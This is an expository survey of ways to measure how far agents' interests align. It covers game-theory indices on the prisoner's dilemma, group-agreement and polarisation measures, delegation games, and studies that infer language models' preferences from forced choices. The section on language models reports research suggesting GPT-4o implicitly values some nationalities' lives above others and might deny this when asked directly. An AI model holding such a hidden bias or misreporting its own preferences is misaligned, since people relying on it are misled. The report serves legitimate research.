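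Turner objected that correlation is symmetric, ignores how the players choose, and gives every cell the same weight. To illustrate the last objection, suppose each player gets a third action, wrecking, which gives both players −10 whatever the other does. Neither would ever use it, and the incentive to defect is unchanged. But five of the nine outcomes now give both players −10, which raises the correlation from −0.69 to 0.93.

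Zizzo acknowledges a related problem, that the correlation changes if we list the same action twice. If each player can agree to cooperate by phone or by letter, with the same effect, the correlation falls to −0.77. Zizzo proposes merging equivalent actions first. That works for exact duplicates but not for wrecking, because wrecking is a different action.

Correlation also ignores which actions lead to which outcomes. Suppose we swap the two unequal outcomes, so that someone who defects alone gets 0 and the other player gets 5:

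| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Ann defects | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Now each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 3 each instead of 1. But the table contains the same four pairs of payoffs as before, so tau is still −2/3 and the correlation is still −0.69. Any measure that depends only on the list of outcomes has the same value for this swapped game as for the prisoner's dilemma.

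### Correspondence of outcomes

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed a similar measure in 1978, the *index of correspondence*, to study how smoothly two people get along. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, explains how to calculate it. For each player, we find three differences in average payoff:

- R is how much the player gains by cooperating instead of defecting.
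- F is how much the player gains if the other cooperates instead of defecting.
- M is how much the player gains if both do the same thing instead of different things.

In the prisoner's dilemma, R is −1.5, F is 3.5 and M is −0.5 for both players. With A for Ann and B for Bob, the index is

2(R_A F_B + F_A R_B + M_A M_B) / (sum of the squares of all six numbers)

which is −20.5/29.5, or −0.69 again. This is no coincidence, because the index equals the correlation whenever the two players' payoffs are equally spread out. Otherwise it is closer to zero. If we multiply Ann's payoffs by ten, the index goes from −0.69 to −0.14, although nobody's preferences have changed. It therefore fails Turner's second criterion. That matters less for couples who rate their satisfaction on the same scale, if we are willing to assume that a 5 means the same to both.

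The index is also the same in the swapped game, but the differences it combines have changed. R is now 3.5 and F is −1.5, which shows that cooperating is beneficial. Reporting the three differences separately would give more information about the game than combining them does.

### A shared part and an opposed part

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write every two-player game as the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. In the common-payoff game, both players get the average of their original payoffs. In the zero-sum game, each player gets their original payoff minus that average.

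| Outcome | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only Bob defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only Ann defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The shared part accounts for 15.3% of the variation in payoffs and the opposed part for 84.7%. Subtracting the second share from the first gives −0.69, which is the index of correspondence. The index always equals this difference, so we can read it like tau, but with shares of variation instead of shares of pairs.

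Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should get if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. If both choose the same place, they divide the customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $400 in total, but they could make $680 if the second vendor went to the airport.

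The best outcome in the shared part is worth $340 to each vendor. In the opposed part, the first vendor can secure $100 at the second's expense. Kalai and Kalai's solution therefore gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240, and the first pays the second $160 to reach this split. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can secure an advantage in the opposed part, so each gets 3.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), a longer paper by the same two people, explains that this requires utility that players can transfer, like money. If we multiply Ann's payoffs by ten, the shared part is highest when she alone defects. This makes sense if the payoffs are in dollars and Ann can compensate Bob, but not if the numbers only represent preferences.

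Splitting games into a potential part and a harmonic part gives a very different picture of the dilemma. In a *potential game*, a single function of the outcome changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. In a *harmonic game*, any move that attracts one player gives someone else a reason to move away. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they don't. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes players' interests as aligned in potential games and anti-aligned in harmonic ones, and reports that every game is the sum of one of each.

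The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. Its potential function is 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Ann and Bob are completely aligned by this measure because the game has no harmonic part, but they are aligned only in their incentives to switch, which lead both of them to defect. The split ignores any harm Bob does to Ann that doesn't affect what she gains by switching, and that harm is what makes mutual defection a problem.

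The two splits often give similar results. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) notes that zero-sum games are generally closely related to harmonic games, and common-payoff games to potential games. However, some zero-sum games are also potential games, including an example in that paper and the opposed part of the dilemma.

### Demands that the players can't both meet

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Axelrod defined the *conflict of interest* between two players as how much of what they might demand cannot be granted. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) gives a formula for this and criticises the idea.

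We can take mutual defection to be the result if the players fail to agree. Each then gets 1, and the most either could hope for is 5. If we plot one player's payoff against the other's, the possible demands fill a square with sides of 4 and an area of 16. Mutual cooperation can satisfy any pair of demands up to 3 each, which cover an area of 4. No outcome satisfies the demands in the remaining area of 12, so the conflict of interest is 12/16, or 3/4. Rescaling a player's payoffs changes both areas by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

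Hausken objects that it makes no sense to count demands the other player would never accept. In the dilemma, Ann can get 5 only if Bob accepts 0, but Bob would get 1 with no agreement. If we rule out such demands, each player can ask for at most 3, and both can get 3 at once, so the conflict of interest drops from 3/4 to zero.

Axelrod and Hausken also disagree about what happens when players lose less by failing to agree. If mutual defection gave each player 2 instead of 1, Axelrod's measure would rise from 3/4 to 8/9. Axelrod reasons that players then have less to lose by holding out. Hausken, who studies games in which each player prefers a different equilibrium, argues that a player who loses nothing by holding out will obviously do so, and that the other player then gives in without open conflict. Both can be right, since Axelrod measures how far the players' interests diverge and Hausken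 wants to measure how often they fight.

### Scoring what a player does

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, answered Turner with a measure that depends on the players' strategies. To find how aligned Bob is with Ann, we hold her strategy fixed and compare what she gets with the worst and best that Bob could have given her:

(Ann's payoff − worst) / (best − worst)

If both defect, Ann gets 1. Bob could have given her 5 by cooperating and could not have given her less than 1, so he scores 0. If both cooperate, Ann gets 3, the most Bob could have given her, so he scores 1. If Bob picks at random, his score in the dilemma is the probability that he cooperates.

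The measure meets all of Turner's criteria except the first. When Ann cooperates and Bob defects, she scores 1 and he scores 0, an asymmetry that correlation can't capture. But the formula doesn't include Bob's own payoffs, so even in a constant-sum game he can score 1 by losing on purpose. Turner considered this an advantage and accepted Kosoy's answer as a solution.

Others replied that this measure solves a different problem. An outcome can be good or bad for Ann, but we usually call agents or incentives aligned, not outcomes. If Bob means to defect but cooperates by pressing the wrong button, he scores 1 without wishing Ann well. And when people ask whether an AI system is aligned with them, they want to know how it would act in a wide range of situations, not how well it served them in one.

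We can take Bob's preferences into account again by assuming that he always chooses what is best for himself. He then scores 1 in common-payoff games and 0 in constant-sum games, as Turner wanted. But he also scores 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the measure no longer distinguishes it from a constant-sum game, even though Ann and Bob both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Assuming that both players are in equilibrium creates another difficulty. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability, so nothing Bob does affects Ann's chance of winning, and his score is 0/0. Kosoy suggests avoiding this by letting Bob choose after he sees Ann's strategy.

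In the swapped game, high scores for both players don't guarantee a good result. If both defect, each scores 1, because defecting is the best thing either can do for the other, but each receives a payoff of only 1. If both cooperate, each receives a payoff of 3 but scores 0. Adding the option of wrecking distorts this measure too. In the original dilemma, it raises Bob's score for mutual defection from 0 to 0.73, because he now gets credit for not wrecking.

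Another reply to Turner proposes comparing rankings of actions instead of outcomes. We rank Bob's actions once by how good they are for him and once by how good they are for Ann, assuming that she responds in her own interest. In the dilemma, the two rankings are exact opposites, so this measure also puts the dilemma at the same extreme as a game of pure conflict.

### Welfare and altruism

Some of the proposals measure how well the players do as a pair. One places their total payoff on a scale from 0, for the lowest total in the table, to 1, for the total they would have if each could get their own best payoff at once. In the dilemma, these totals are 2 and 10, so mutual cooperation, with a total of 6, scores (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. A single defection scores 0.375 and mutual defection scores 0. This measure handles the swapped game correctly, since mutual cooperation still scores higher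 than mutual defection.

Stavrianos proposed a simpler version for the game as a whole: the best total payoff the players can reach minus the sum of their separate best payoffs. For the dilemma, it gives 6 − 10 = −4. Both versions add Ann's utilities to Bob's, so the result depends on how each player's utilities are scaled. If we multiply Ann's payoffs by ten, the first version gives 0.9 when she alone defects and 0.56 when both cooperate.

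We can instead measure how much the players would have to care about each other to cooperate. Suppose each adds w times the other's payoff to their own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when w reaches 2/3. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines a similar measure for any game. It is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that we must add to each player's payoff for some equilibrium to give the highest total. For the dilemma, the level is 2, because 3 + 6 × 2 equals 5 + 5 × 2.

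Wrecking doesn't affect this measure, because no player is tempted to do it. The swapped game has a level of 0, because selfish players already cooperate in it. But the measure doesn't show how opposed the players are. In a constant-sum game, every outcome has the highest possible total payoff, so the level is 0 whenever there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises. This is the same level as in a common-payoff game.

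We can also use choices to estimate how much a player cares about the other. If Bob cooperates when he expects Ann to cooperate, he gives up 2 to get her 3 more, which makes sense only if he values her payoff at least 2/3 as much as his own. If he defects when he expects her to defect, he refuses to give up 1 to get her 4 more, so he values her payoff at most 1/4 as much as his own.

Turner's critics pointed out that this makes sense only if the payoffs are something like money. If they are utilities, they already include whatever Bob feels about Ann, and if he knowingly cooperates, he isn't really in a prisoner's dilemma. Turner replied that people can have preferences without always acting on them. This happens when people make mistakes, but if Bob always acted against his payoffs, it would be hard to say in what sense they represented his preferences.

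Kelley and Thibaut use two tables. The *given* table records what each person would want if they considered only themselves, and the *effective* table records what they want after taking the other's feelings into account. In Borden's example of a couple deciding who will clean their apartment, the index of correspondence is 0.16 for the given table and 0.61 for the effective one.

The same distinction matters for the dilemma. If the payoffs are in euros and each player cares only about their own payoff, their utilities have a correlation of −0.69. If each values the other's euros at two thirds of their own, the correlation is 0.64. We therefore can't determine from a payoff table in euros how far two people's preferences agree unless we also know how much they care about each other.

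## Agreement among more than two agents

Two people can have exactly opposite rankings, but three people can't all have rankings opposite to one another's. Someone who reverses Ann's ranking disagrees with her about every pair of outcomes. A third person whose ranking has no ties must agree with one of the two on each pair, so whenever they disagree with Ann, they agree with the person who reversed her ranking.

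### The floor on disagreement

When three people rank outcomes, at least two of them agree on the order of any two outcomes. At most two of the three pairs of people can therefore disagree about that order, so the average of their three taus can't be lower than 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

The same reasoning works for a group of n people. Take two outcomes, x and y, and let M be the majority's lead, which is the number of people on the larger side minus the number on the smaller side. Give each person +1 if they prefer x and −1 if they prefer y. The square of the total is M². If we multiply out the square, each person's number times itself gives 1, for a total of n. The rest is twice the sum, over all pairs of people, of +1 for each pair that agrees and −1 for each pair that disagrees. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people, so their average score is

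(M² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The group's average tau is the average of this number over all pairs of outcomes. If n is even, M can be 0, and the lowest possible average is −1/(n − 1). If n is odd, M is at least 1, and the lowest is −1/n.

| Number of people | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average tau | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/5 | −1/5 | −1/101 |

A group's average tau is lowest when the group splits as evenly as possible between a ranking and its reverse. For six people, this minimum is −0.2, a value that would indicate only mild disagreement between two people.

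Counting strength of preference makes the lowest possible average correlation slightly lower when the number of agents is odd. If three people each want the only ticket to a concert and don't care which of the other two gets it if they don't, their utilities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each pair has a correlation of −1/2. For any number of agents n, the average correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), because the sum of n arrows of length 1 can't have a negative squared length.

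### Pairwise averages and consensus

Because the floor depends on the size of the group, average tau can change when nothing about the group changes except its size. Suppose two people rank a, b, c and one ranks c, b, a. Their average tau is −1/3. If three more people with the same rankings join them, it rises to −1/15, although two thirds of the group still face one third. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, rule this out with an axiom called replication invariance. They combine it with five others:

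- The effect of one person's change of mind about a pair doesn't depend on the other pairs.
- Renaming the outcomes makes no difference.
- Cohesiveness rises when someone joins the majority on the only pair in dispute.
- The measure can reach both 0 and 1.
- If people change sides one at a time, the effect of each change grows or shrinks by equal steps.

The measures that meet all six differ only in a number γ between 1/4 and 3/4, which is the cohesiveness of four people who split three to one on every pair of outcomes. If γ is 1/4, cohesiveness is the average of (M/n)² over all pairs of outcomes. This equals the average tau between two people drawn at random when the same person can be drawn twice. If γ is 1/2, cohesiveness is the average of M/n.

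The choice of γ can decide which of two groups is more cohesive. In one group of four, everyone ranks a first, but two people rank the other outcomes b, c, d and two rank them d, c, b. In the other group, three people rank a, b, c, d and one ranks d, c, b, a.

| | Everyone agrees on a | One dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cohesiveness with γ = 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cohesiveness with γ = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
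| Cohesiveness with γ = 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

We can also compare each person with a consensus instead of with the other people. The *Kemeny ranking* of a group is the ranking with the fewest reversed pairs in total against its members' rankings. If the majority's preferences on all the pairs form a ranking, that is the Kemeny ranking. In that case, (n + M)/2 people agree with it on each pair and (n − M)/2 disagree, so its average tau with the members is the average of M/n over all the pairs. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, call the average of M/n the *agreement index*.

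Majority preferences don't always form a ranking. If three people rank a, b, c, then b, c, a, and then c, a, b, a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The average of M/n is 1/3, but no ranking has an average tau above 1/9 with the three people's rankings. If two people rank a, b, c and one ranks c, b, a, the average of M/n is again 1/3, but the consensus ranking a, b, c also has an average tau of 1/3 with the group. The average tau between pairs of people is −1/3 in both groups, the minimum for three people, so it doesn't show that only the second group has a good compromise.

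One member can also score low even when the average is high. Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, describe three managers choosing among projects a, b and c. One wants all three, one wants only b and c, and one wants none. Each manager's score is the share of projects on which the decision matches that manager's wishes. Choosing b and c gives scores of 2/3, 1 and 1/3, and the average of 2/3 is the highest possible. Choosing all three projects gives 1, 2/3 and 0, so the median is still 2/3 even though one manager gets the lowest possible score.

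### Two camps or no camps

Suppose six people rank three outcomes. In one group, three people rank them a, b, c and three rank them c, b, a. In another, each of the six possible orders has one supporter. Both groups split three to three on every pair of outcomes, so the average tau between pairs of people is −1/5 in both, the lowest possible value. Comparing each group with a consensus ranking doesn't distinguish them either, because every ranking has an average tau of 0 with each group. In the first group, a machine that adopts one camp's ranking therefore gets the same average as one that adopts a ranking between the two camps.

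All of Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz's measures also give both groups the lowest score. They mention arguments for ranking the groups either way, since the camps are at least united internally but their opposition may lead to more conflict. In *Do we agree?* (2016), they argue that averaging the distances between pairs of people loses important information, and that a measure should consider the whole group at once.

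Faliszewski and colleagues separate the two cases by allowing more than one consensus ranking. Let κ₁ be the total number of reversed pairs between the group and the best single ranking. Let κ₂ be the total if we choose two rankings and compare each person with the nearer one, and so on for κ₃ and beyond. With n people and p pairs of outcomes,

polarisation = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (np)

diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + … + κₙ/n) / (np)

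For the two camps, κ₁ is 9 and κ₂ is 0, because one ranking for each camp matches everyone exactly. For the group with all six orders, κ₁ is also 9, but κ₂ is 4, because any two rankings leave four people with at least one reversed pair each. The table adds a third group, in which two people rank the outcomes a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and two rank them c, a, b.

| Six people | Average tau | Agreement index | Polarisation | Diversity |
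|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite camps | −0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All six orders | −0.20 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Three camps | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The polarisation of 0.56 is high partly because there are only three outcomes. Faliszewski and colleagues find that when every possible order has equal support, polarisation is 0.232 with eight candidates and 0.024 with 500.

The last row is harder to defend, because the index rates the three camps as less polarised than a group with no camps at all. This happens because the index measures only the improvement from one ranking to two. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026), which studies ballots that list approved candidates, acknowledges that three or more united but opposed groups could also count as maximally polarised, and leaves an index for them to future work. The weights in the diversity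 index are also unsettled. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) points out that there is no obvious way to weight the κs and that earlier papers chose differently.

A survey that asks only about pairs can miss the difference between the groups. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking for the best of three outcomes can reveal it. In the two-camp group, three people pick a, three pick c and nobody picks b. In the group with all six orders, each outcome gets two votes. But larger groups can match on every menu of up to three outcomes and differ on menus of four, and the same is true for any other menu size.

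Ouaguenouni and colleagues also compare two ways to measure how far a single outcome divides a group. One is the variance of its place in people's rankings. The other, *divisiveness*, is calculated by splitting the group, for each rival outcome, into those who prefer the rival and those who don't, then comparing the outcome's average place in the two groups. With 15 outcomes, an outcome that half the people rank first and half rank last has a variance of 49 and a divisiveness of 14. If only 5% rank it first and the rest rank it last, the variance falls to 9.3 but the divisiveness is still 14. Divisiveness therefore detects a small minority that variance would mostly miss, but doesn't measure its size. Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, study how people could manipulate such measures.

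### Drawing two agents at random

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model of public controversy to groups of people and AI systems. Each agent has at most one goal in each *problem area*, such as shopping for groceries. Any two goals have a conflict value from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). The group's misalignment in an area is the probability that two different agents, drawn at random, have incompatible goals.

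With two mutually exclusive goals and an even split, this probability is n/(2(n − 1)), which is also the largest possible share of pairs of agents who disagree about two outcomes. With k such goals and an even split, it approaches (k − 1)/k as the group grows. Kierans and colleagues treat that as the upper limit, but small groups can exceed it. For example, the probability is 1 for two agents with incompatible goals, and also for three agents with three incompatible goals. All three can oppose one another because each can want something different, which is impossible when they are choosing between only two outcomes.

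In Kierans and colleagues' main example, the agents are a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. Each agent gives each area a weight from 0 to 1, and the conflict between two agents is multiplied by the square root of the product of their weights. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (weight 0.6) and the recommender wants to maximise the bill (weight 1). The example sets the conflict between these goals at 0.9, so this pair contributes 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.70.

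| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The average over both areas is 0.26. The separate scores are more useful because they show that the problem is in household goods, mostly between the customer and the recommender. But the weights and conflict values are assumptions, so the example only shows how the model works and doesn't measure any real shop.

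The score also depends heavily on how many agents of each kind we count. If there are 98 identical customers instead of one, nearly all random pairs consist of two customers, who don't conflict. Misalignment over household goods then drops from 0.42 to 0.02, even though each customer faces the same recommender as before. Kierans and colleagues assume that all agents are equally likely to be drawn and acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in power. For a system that deals with everyone, it would be better to average only over pairs that include the system.

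### Delegation games

In a *delegation game*, each person has a machine that acts for them, and the machines' choices together determine what everyone gets. Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each from 0 to 1, to separate the ways this can go wrong.

*Individual alignment* measures how closely a machine's preferences match those of its own user. It equals 1 minus half the distance between their standardised utilities, so it is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.

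*Collective alignment* compares the machines with one another. We add up their utilities to get the group's welfare, then find how far each machine's standardised utilities are from it. Collective alignment is 1 minus the average of these distances, with machines that have larger utilities counting for more. It is 1 only if all the machines have the same preferences.

*Individual capability* measures how well a machine does for itself, given what the others do, on a scale from its worst available payoff to its best. The formula is Kosoy's, with the machine's own payoff in place of the other player's.

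*Collective capability* is the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the machines achieve. If it is 1/2, their welfare exceeds what they would get without cooperating by at least half of the difference between welfare in the worst equilibrium and the best welfare they could reach.

In the full version of the route example, the passengers' payoffs differ from their cars':

| Route of car 1, route of car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
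|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues calculate individual alignments of 1/3 for the first car and 5/6 for the second, and a collective alignment of 1/3 between the cars. They use the largest gap as the norm to keep the numbers simple, although it isn't strictly convex. The straight-line norm gives 0.24, 0.90 and 0.35.

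Competent but selfish cars both take the Autobahn, as before, and the passengers get 5 in total out of a possible 10. If the cars cooperate fully, they take different routes, and the cars' total is 8 whichever one takes the beachfront. But the passengers get 10 if the first car takes it and only 6 if the second does. Better cooperation between the cars may therefore help the passengers a lot or very little.

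### The limit on what people lose

Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem limits the *welfare regret*, which is how far the people's average payoff falls short of the best available average. The regret is at most

(4K/n) × sum of m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

The first term accounts for poor individual alignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of machine i, m̂ᵢ is the length of its user's utility vector after we subtract the average or midpoint of the utilities, and K is a constant that depends on the norm.

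The second term covers poor capabilities. The machines' average payoff is w⋆ at best, w₀ in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε in the worst near-equilibrium that their individual mistakes allow. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the machines' units into the people's. R accounts for machines that weigh their users differently than we do. It can be zero if the machines use the same relative weights or all have the same preferences.

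When both cars take the Autobahn, the three parts are 2.33, 0.67 and 0.67, so the theorem limits the regret to 3.67. The actual regret is 2.5. But the passengers' average payoff ranges from 1.5 to 5, so their regret can't exceed 3.5 anyway, and the theorem adds nothing here. It becomes useful when the machines are much better aligned than these cars.

Even the best available outcome may not give every player their favourite. A second result is that its average shortfall is at most K times the average length of the players' utilities times (1 − collective alignment). For the cars, this limit is 1 × 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the actual shortfall, because each car's favourite outcome gives it 6 and the best average they can reach is 4.

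Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes to see how the measures affect welfare. They varied one measure at a time, kept the other three at 0.9, and averaged the results of 25 games at each step. People's welfare rose with all four measures, but alignment mattered more than capabilities. The researchers attribute this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in small games, so it may not hold in larger ones. In games with up to a thousand outcomes, welfare still rose with each measure, but the theoretical limits were looser.

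They also tried to estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, we need to know what else the machines could have achieved, which we may never see if they always play at the same level. We also have to watch the machines alone and together, because one that does well alone may cooperate badly.

### Nearly the same preferences, nearly the worst result

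Sourbut and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium can be almost the worst possible result even when every machine is perfectly competent and perfectly aligned with its user, and collective alignment is as close to 1 as we like. Their proof uses the *traveller's dilemma*. In the usual version, two travellers each claim a whole number of euros from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the traveller who claimed less receives their own claim plus 2 euros, and the other receives that same lower claim minus 2 euros.

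The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they have nearly the same preferences. If we weight all pairs of claims equally, the correlation is 0.99 and the collective alignment is 0.92. Both would be happy with 100 each. But if one claims 100, the other can get 101 by claiming 99, and then the first does better by claiming 98. The same reasoning applies to every claim above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Raising the maximum claim brings the collective alignment closer to 1 and makes the equilibrium worse relative to what they could have had.

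The small differences between the travellers' preferences cause all the harm because they decide every choice between neighbouring claims, while the large shared interest affects only outcomes that neither traveller can bring about alone. Two travellers who could make a binding agreement would both claim 100, so collective capability matters even among agents who want nearly the same thing.

### Perfect alignment with the wrong weights

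Even if every machine has exactly its user's preferences and the machines cooperate perfectly, the users' total welfare may not be the highest possible. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that the result is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no user could do better without another doing worse.

Suppose only one of two cars can take the Autobahn. Taking it is worth 10 to Ann, who is on her way to hospital, and 1 to Bob, who is going shopping. Ann's car divides her utilities by ten, and Bob's car doubles his. Each car still ranks every lottery as its passenger does, so both individual alignments are 1. But the cars' total utility rises by 1 if Ann gets the Autobahn and by 2 if Bob does. If the cars cooperate to maximise that total, Bob gets the Autobahn, and the passengers' total utility rises by 1 instead of 10.

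Sourbut and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every machine's utilities are the same multiple of its user's. We can't check this by comparing each machine with its own user, because rescaling a machine's utilities doesn't change its individual alignment. Someone has to decide how much a gain for Ann counts relative to a gain for Bob, and the machines have to use the same weights.

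## Measured agreement between people and language models

Every measure of overlap compares two rankings. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no ordered list of outcomes that researchers can look up, so they infer its ranking from its answers. The ranking they infer depends a great deal on how they ask.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order, because a model may favour one label regardless of the outcome it is attached to.

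They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

came as close as possible to the observed share of answers in favour of x. The function Φ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 84% and a gap of 2 into 98%. Strength of preference here means how consistently a model chooses, not how it ranks lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues checked one against the other and found that in more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes.

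For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3% when coin tosses simulated a model answering at random. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and separate lists of religions, animal species, countries and policies, and found an average of 94.4%.

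Mazeika and colleagues compared models with one another using the cosine of the angle between their utilities, which equals the correlation if each model's utilities average zero. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge had more similar utilities. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the models may start from different beliefs about the world. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to the news that it has been.

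### Asking the same thing differently

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale of answers. Reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text shouldn't matter, but it often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114 of the scale, the standard deviation between countries in the survey data.

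In another test, the models rated pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Requiring a model to explain itself before giving a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues had also tested rewording by translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels and putting the questions after long stretches of programming text. For both GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

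The two results are compatible. A shift that affects all answers equally doesn't change a correlation, but it does change Khan and colleagues' measure. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders before fitting anything, and many of their outcomes are so far apart that a small shift can't change which one a model picks.

The sharpest disagreement is about near-ties. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, and it favoured some countries over others when no neutral answer was available but chose the neutral answer for every pair when one was.

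If the forced answers rank the 11 countries without ties, GPT-4o's two rankings are at half the maximum distance from each other under the half-point penalty for ties. That distance is 0 on tau's scale, the score we would expect for two unrelated rankings.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely produced the preference. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that their method already allows for indifference. They argue that a model with no preference tends to give the same letter whichever way round the options are, so averaging over both orders produces an even split. They had also noted that GPT-4o might deny valuing lives unequally if asked outright. The neutral answer could therefore reflect real indifference, or it could be a trained response that hides a slight but consistent lean, and the choices alone don't show which. To predict what a system will do, it seems best to use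 the format closest to the decisions it will face, some of which won't have a neutral option.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models' choices between risky options rarely form cycles, but treats ignoring economically irrelevant features of the question as a separate property. A model can therefore have an orderly ranking under each wording of a question even if that ranking changes with the wording.

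Judgements about amounts are less consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studies software that asks a language model how much a person would pay for things. If the model estimates 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would accept 10 dollars to swap the first for the second. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. This is a bigger problem for correlations and angles, which use strength of preference, than for counts of reversed pairs.

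### Comparisons with people

Few of these studies compare models directly with people. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer the survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would, and measured the straight-line distance between sets of answers. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio fell to 1.94 when a program optimised the prompts using some of the human answers. Averaging may explain part of the gap, because combining many people's answers pulls a country's result towards the middle of each scale, while a model gives a single answer.

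*UtilityBench* (2026) reports closer agreement on the narrower question of how serious the consequences of different errors would be. Twenty-five people judged 1,500 cases by best–worst scaling, picking the most and least serious cases from each small set. Language models judged the same cases, and Spearman's rho between the people's combined ranking and the models' combined ranking was 0.71.

Karnysheva and colleagues, who proposed strict preference overlap, tested three models as in-car assistants. The models had to judge which of 40 objects, such as an umbrella or a laptop, would be most useful in each of 23 situations. The study compared their judgments with the preferences of one "model user", which sorted the objects into at most four levels. Because it used only one user, the scores don't show how well the models would match a sample of drivers.

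A model's answers about pairs can contradict one another, so Karnysheva and colleagues tried several ways to turn them into a ranking. The table shows two of these methods and one in which the model rates each object separately. The distance is the number of reversed pairs, plus the same half-point penalty for ties.

| Method | Overlap, GPT-4 | Overlap, Llama 2 | Distance, GPT-4 | Distance, Llama 2 |
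|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank objects by comparisons won | 0.85 | 0.68 | 241.5 | 254.1 |
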